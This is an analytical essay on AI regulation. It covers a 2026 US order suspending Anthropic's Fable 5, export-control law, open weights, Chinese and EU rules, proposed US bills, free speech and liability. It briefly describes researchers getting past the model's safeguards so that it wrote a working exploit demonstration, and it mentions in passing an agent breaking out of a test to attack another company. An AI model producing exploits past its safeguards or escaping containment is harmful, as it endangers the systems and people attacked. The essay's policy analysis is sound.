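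Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, describe the Chinese release as a response to the American order. But Z.ai must have trained the model well before 12 June, so the order can have affected little more than the timing and the advertising, which promised borderless access. Their broader point, that the shutdown gave foreign customers a good reason not to depend on an American hosted model, is more convincing.

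### Eighteen days in June

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), they essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, as Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It repeated the exploit test on other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass added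 almost no risk. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and officials may also have feared that one bypass would lead to others.

On 26 June the department let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to meet these commitments or circumstances change.

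Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. It interrupts more harmless coding work too.

The recall worked technically because Anthropic held the weights. It could remove the models within hours, change a filter and restore them, which nobody could have done with GLM-5.2. But the recall also cut off American customers whom the order did not cover, because the only quick option Anthropic had was to cut off everyone.

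The order's treatment of employees was self-defeating in another way because, as Rozenshtein points out, it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect when they say that such a ban excludes most of the engineers at American laboratories. They cite the share of technical staff who are foreign-born, up to 70% at the leading laboratories, but the export rules do not treat citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign, wherever they were born.

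### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can send one without first consulting the public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses and users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied equally to others, such as a Canadian nurse. The other lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

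Both provisions require an export. Sending a model's weights abroad would probably count, but Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers. The government could also invoke the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code.

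Harvard Law Review finds little support for treating query access to a model as a release. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. That exclusion weakens the government's most likely reply, that a rival could ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers.

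Rozenshtein thinks a better argument rests on the model's answers. If Fable gave someone instructions for building a controlled cyberattack tool, those instructions might themselves be controlled "technology". Just Security likewise treats outputs as a separate problem from weights. But a theory about dangerous answers would support a ban on those answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. The letter named the models but did not specify which controlled items their answers might help someone make.

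In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. That suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover such use. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the department lifted it a week later, so the letter had achieved its purpose before any judge ruled on it.

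### How publishing removes the control

American export rules exclude public material. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation, unclassified technology or software is "published" once people can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on a public website counts, and so does sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal if the author intends it to become public.

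Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used this exclusion. That seems doubtful, because Fable 5 was widely available as a service but nobody could download its weights or pass them on.

The government applied the same exclusion to AI in January 2025. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, put model weights on the export-control list for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training the model had taken at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Open weights needed no licence, and the rule put no new limits on using a model through an app or a programming interface.

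The threshold would also have risen as open models grew. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule did not control a closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced published one. For example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence while the largest open model had taken 10²⁶, but not after another company published one that had taken 3 × 10²⁶. The closed model would have been the same, but withholding it would have made less difference.

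Derivatives of open models were also free of control, up to a limit on further training. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If that model had taken 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer could have added 10²⁶ more, which was the threshold for controlling a closed model.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. The rule's treatment of open weights is still worth studying because the general exclusion for published material remains. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives a practical reason for the exemption, which is that nobody can contain weights after publication. This is a good reason not to control weights that are already public, but it doesn't explain why the developer should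 be free to publish them in the first place, when somebody could still prevent their release.

The exclusion also makes the less careful choice legally easier. A developer that shares weights with ten vetted foreign laboratories, and forbids them to pass the files on, has not published them and could need licences. If it posts the same files publicly, it falls outside the rules. The H5N1 papers raised a similar problem in 2012, when withholding part of a paper risked triggering export controls.

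Lawmakers and officials could change this, because the exclusion already has exceptions. Published encryption software stays under control unless it meets extra conditions. Files posted online that a 3D printer or other machine can use directly to make a firearm also stay under control. Model weights resemble these gun files more than a scientific paper, because the user needs a suitable machine but no understanding of the contents. But controls can come too late. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed to take down its plans for a plastic pistol, but by then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times.

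After an open model is published, a government can still pressure the companies that host or run it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. American officials have considered other measures against Chinese open models, and the Treasury Secretary said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Sanctions could deter American cloud companies from hosting a model as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run at home, but they would do much less to limit the use of a small model that runs on a laptop.

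### China and Europe

China already reviews models before the public can use them. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, a company offering a public AI service must pass a security assessment and file its model with the internet regulator. More than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025. The regulator can also fine or suspend the provider, which is responsible for what its model produces. These powers cover services within China and were not designed for judging what a foreigner might do with downloaded weights. Much of the review concerns political content.

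On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which is the kind of access the American order cut off in June. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which implies that a company might need permission for a new open release, at least if the technology is on the list.

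The ministry has said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Registration gives officials notice of an export, but any decision to hold back a strong model like K3 would be political. So far the Chinese government has mostly encouraged openness.

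The European Union regulates putting a model on its market, whether the developer hosts the model or publishes it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their market access (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The AI Act's research provisions exempt some unreleased models from these rules.

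Developers of open-source models need not prepare the technical documents that other developers must supply to regulators and customers, but they still have duties on copyright and training data. This exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents, even if anyone can download it. Unlike the American threshold of 2025, this one does not rise when someone publishes a larger model.

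A developer can also lose the open-source relief because of its licence terms. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence limits it to research or requires companies with very many users to ask for permission. Llama would probably not qualify because of its clause about 700 million monthly users. The guidelines do allow narrow restrictions aimed at safety.

| Measure | Using a hosted model | Publishing weights |
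|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | No new limits | No licence needed |
| US order, June 2026 (lifted) | Licence needed for any foreign national | Export rules exclude published material |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Outside the draft | Exempt if already public, otherwise simplified licensing |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered, with fewer duties for weaker open-source models |

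The European approach is the most consistent of these, because the main safety duties still apply to a developer who releases a powerful model openly. But the Commission can withdraw a hosted model far more effectively than one whose weights have been published. To keep dangerous weights out of circulation, it would have to act before they are published, and the Act does not generally require developers to wait for the Commission's approval.

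### The American bills

No US law sets up such a system for frontier models, the most capable ones. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the order expressly disclaimed licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic by letter.

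Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
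- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a judgment at release. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators inside the company could also catch problems during a model's training or internal use, which a release permit would miss. Neither act could control what Moonshot or Z.ai publishes in China.

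Several states already have laws on frontier models. California's has been in force since January, and New York's takes effect at the start of 2027. These laws mostly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which gives officials better information but little power to stop a release.

### The case for regulating use

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* states the opposing position in its title. On this view, the law should prohibit certain uses of AI and not regulate the models themselves. The same model can write letters for a hospital or for a fraudster, and a rule about the model applies equally to both uses. A rule about fraud applies whether the fraudster used a hosted model, an open one or no model at all, and it doesn't go out of date when a new model appears.

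Buytaert's principle that responsibility follows control helps determine who should be responsible for what. If a hospital downloads a model and uses it to decide which patients a doctor sees first, the hospital chose the task and can check the results. The developer can't see the patients or switch the model off, so it makes sense for the hospital to be responsible for testing the model on that task. If the hospital uses a hosted model, the provider controls the filters and updates and should be responsible for them.

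Some laws already act on use. The AI Act treats AI used in employment as high-risk, and Illinois and New York City have their own rules for employers. Such laws work fairly well because an employer has an address, keeps records and wants to stay in business. It also knows what it is using the model for, which the developer may never find out.

A person planning a cyberattack has already decided to break the law, so another law against the attack adds little unless it makes detection more likely or the punishment harsher. Laws that regulate use in this way are enforced after the attack, or at best during the preparations, if the police learn of them.

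A law on use can also require providers to check each use in advance. Reddie sees American policy moving this way, from controlling weights and hardware to asking who should have access and for what purpose. He warns that providers then have to monitor users and judge their intentions, although the providers' commercial interests may differ from the public's. Open weights have no such provider, so this kind of law covers only hosted models, and a developer could avoid it by publishing the weights.

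The International Center for Law and Economics, which wants lighter rules on models, argues for dropping export controls that don't work and keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. This position is compatible with strict rules on use, but it doesn't settle what to do about a model that makes some rare but terrible use much easier. Even Buytaert would let a government block some releases in that case.

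### The case for testing first

The main argument for testing every sufficiently capable model before release is that nobody can recall open weights if a later test goes badly. The argument applies even to careful developers, because they can also be wrong, and to hosted models if a few days of misuse could do great damage.

Days before the June order, Amodei wrote in an essay, which Rozenshtein quotes, that government officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessment found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. When the government used such a power on his company, Anthropic objected that the process was not transparent or grounded in technical facts. This objection is consistent with the essay, but a company that supports regulation in general will probably always object to the first decision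 against it.

A piece in Tech Policy Press made a similar argument about open models during the dispute over the industry's July letter. It called banning them a terrible idea but opposed exempting them from duties to reduce risk, because even ordinary use of a model can cause harm that its developer could foresee.

How well mandatory testing works depends heavily on which models count as capable. Suppose that developers plan to release 100 models in a year, one of which is dangerous, and that tests have a 70% chance of catching it. Each test costs $10 million. The tests also wrongly block 2% of the harmless models, each of which would have been worth $500 million. Testing all 100 costs about $2 billion, including the lost value of the blocked models, so it is worthwhile only if the dangerous model would do at least $2.8 billion of harm. If officials knew in advance that the dangerous model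 was among the ten most capable, and tested only those, the harm needed to justify testing would fall to about $270 million.

These figures are invented, but they show why a high threshold can be better than a low one even for somebody very worried about catastrophe. Choosing the threshold is difficult. Training computation is easy to count, but a threshold based on it would miss a small model trained on unusually dangerous data. A model's abilities matter more, but an official has to test the model to measure them. A sensible rule might use computation to decide which models need a quick test, and the results of that test to decide which need a thorough one.

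Other countries will keep publishing, so an American or European test may only delay the first dangerous release. The test can also give hospitals or software makers early warning of it.

### Are model weights speech?

American law makes it especially hard for officials to stop people from publishing something. Courts presume that a prior restraint, meaning an order or licence requirement that prevents speech in advance, is unconstitutional. The presumption is strong but not absolute. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government abandoned the case six months later, after others had published similar information.

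The best-known case about software is *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government said he needed an export licence. By the time his case reached an appeal court, the rules let people export source code in a printed book but required a licence to post the same code online. In 1999 the court ruled for him, two to one, holding that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection.

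*Bernstein*, which opponents of AI licensing often rely on, is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, then never issued a replacement because the government relaxed its encryption rules. The judges had also left open whether all software is expressive. Their reasoning depended on people reading and writing source code, and they did not extend it to object code.

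This reasoning applies poorly to model weights, because no one writes them number by number or can read an idea off them as a cryptographer reads a program. Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. But researchers publish weights to show other researchers what they have made, and those researchers learn from analyzing them. A court could protect publication for that reason without deciding that each number is a statement.

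The government's reason for objecting would also matter. A rule against publishing models that can break into computers is about what the models do. If officials blocked a model because its output criticised the president, they would be suppressing opinions, and calling the measure a safety rule should not make it lawful. A licensing law broad enough to allow both kinds of restriction would be vulnerable to challenge even if weights themselves got little protection. A ban on publishing a paper that describes a training method would face much the same objections as in Bernstein's case, however the law treated the weights.

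The June order concerned a hosted model, so it raised the slightly different question of users' access to answers. Legion Legaltech argues that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". Congress has protected such materials from some economic sanctions, but Harvard Law Review points out that the export law behind the order has no equivalent protection.

A licensing system could include safeguards for speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, the government must be the one to go to court to keep a film off the screen, and the court must rule promptly. For models, this might mean published test thresholds, a fixed deadline and a judge's approval for any lasting block. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. The June letter had neither, and it reached Anthropic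 without warning.

The *Freedman* requirement that review finish by a short deadline is harder to apply to open weights. If a censor misses the deadline, a court can still stop later showings of the film, but no ruling can recall a dangerous model's weights once the developer has published them. Courts might therefore accept a longer review for weights than for films, though probably only for models that had already shown a dangerous ability in testing. The deadline for a hosted model could be short, since the government could still ask a court to suspend access afterwards.

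### What liability can add

Liability lets people who have suffered harm claim compensation. Courts have the best information, because they know what happened, and no official has to predict which models will be dangerous. A developer who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to test for them. Liability also avoids most of the problems with prior restraint, since the developer may publish first and be held liable later.

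The EU is about to rely more on liability. Member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A maker can normally escape liability for a defect that appeared only after the sale, unless the defect arose from software or updates still under the maker's control. This exception is close to Buytaert's principle. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025.

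Liability in the United States is developing mainly through lawsuits. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite Florida's claim that OpenAI sold a defective product. The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This would cover an agent that broke out of a test and attacked another company.

None of this works well for the largest harms, because a company can lose no more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, and a $50 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected damage is $500 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the developer itself can expect to lose only 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, so its shareholders would do better without the safeguard.

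Open weights also make liability harder to prove. A victim might have to show which model an attacker used, who had altered it since release, and whether the attacker could have done the same harm with another. Everyone who released or altered the model could blame someone else. With a hosted model, the provider's logs may show which model was used, if the provider kept them. Chinese developers may have no assets that an American or European court can reach, and a student who publishes a fine-tuned model may have none.

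Compulsory insurance would help with companies that can't pay damages. An insurer would want test results before setting a price, and it might refuse to cover the release of a model that nobody had examined. But insurers price ordinary accidents using long records of past claims, and they have almost no such records for AI disasters.
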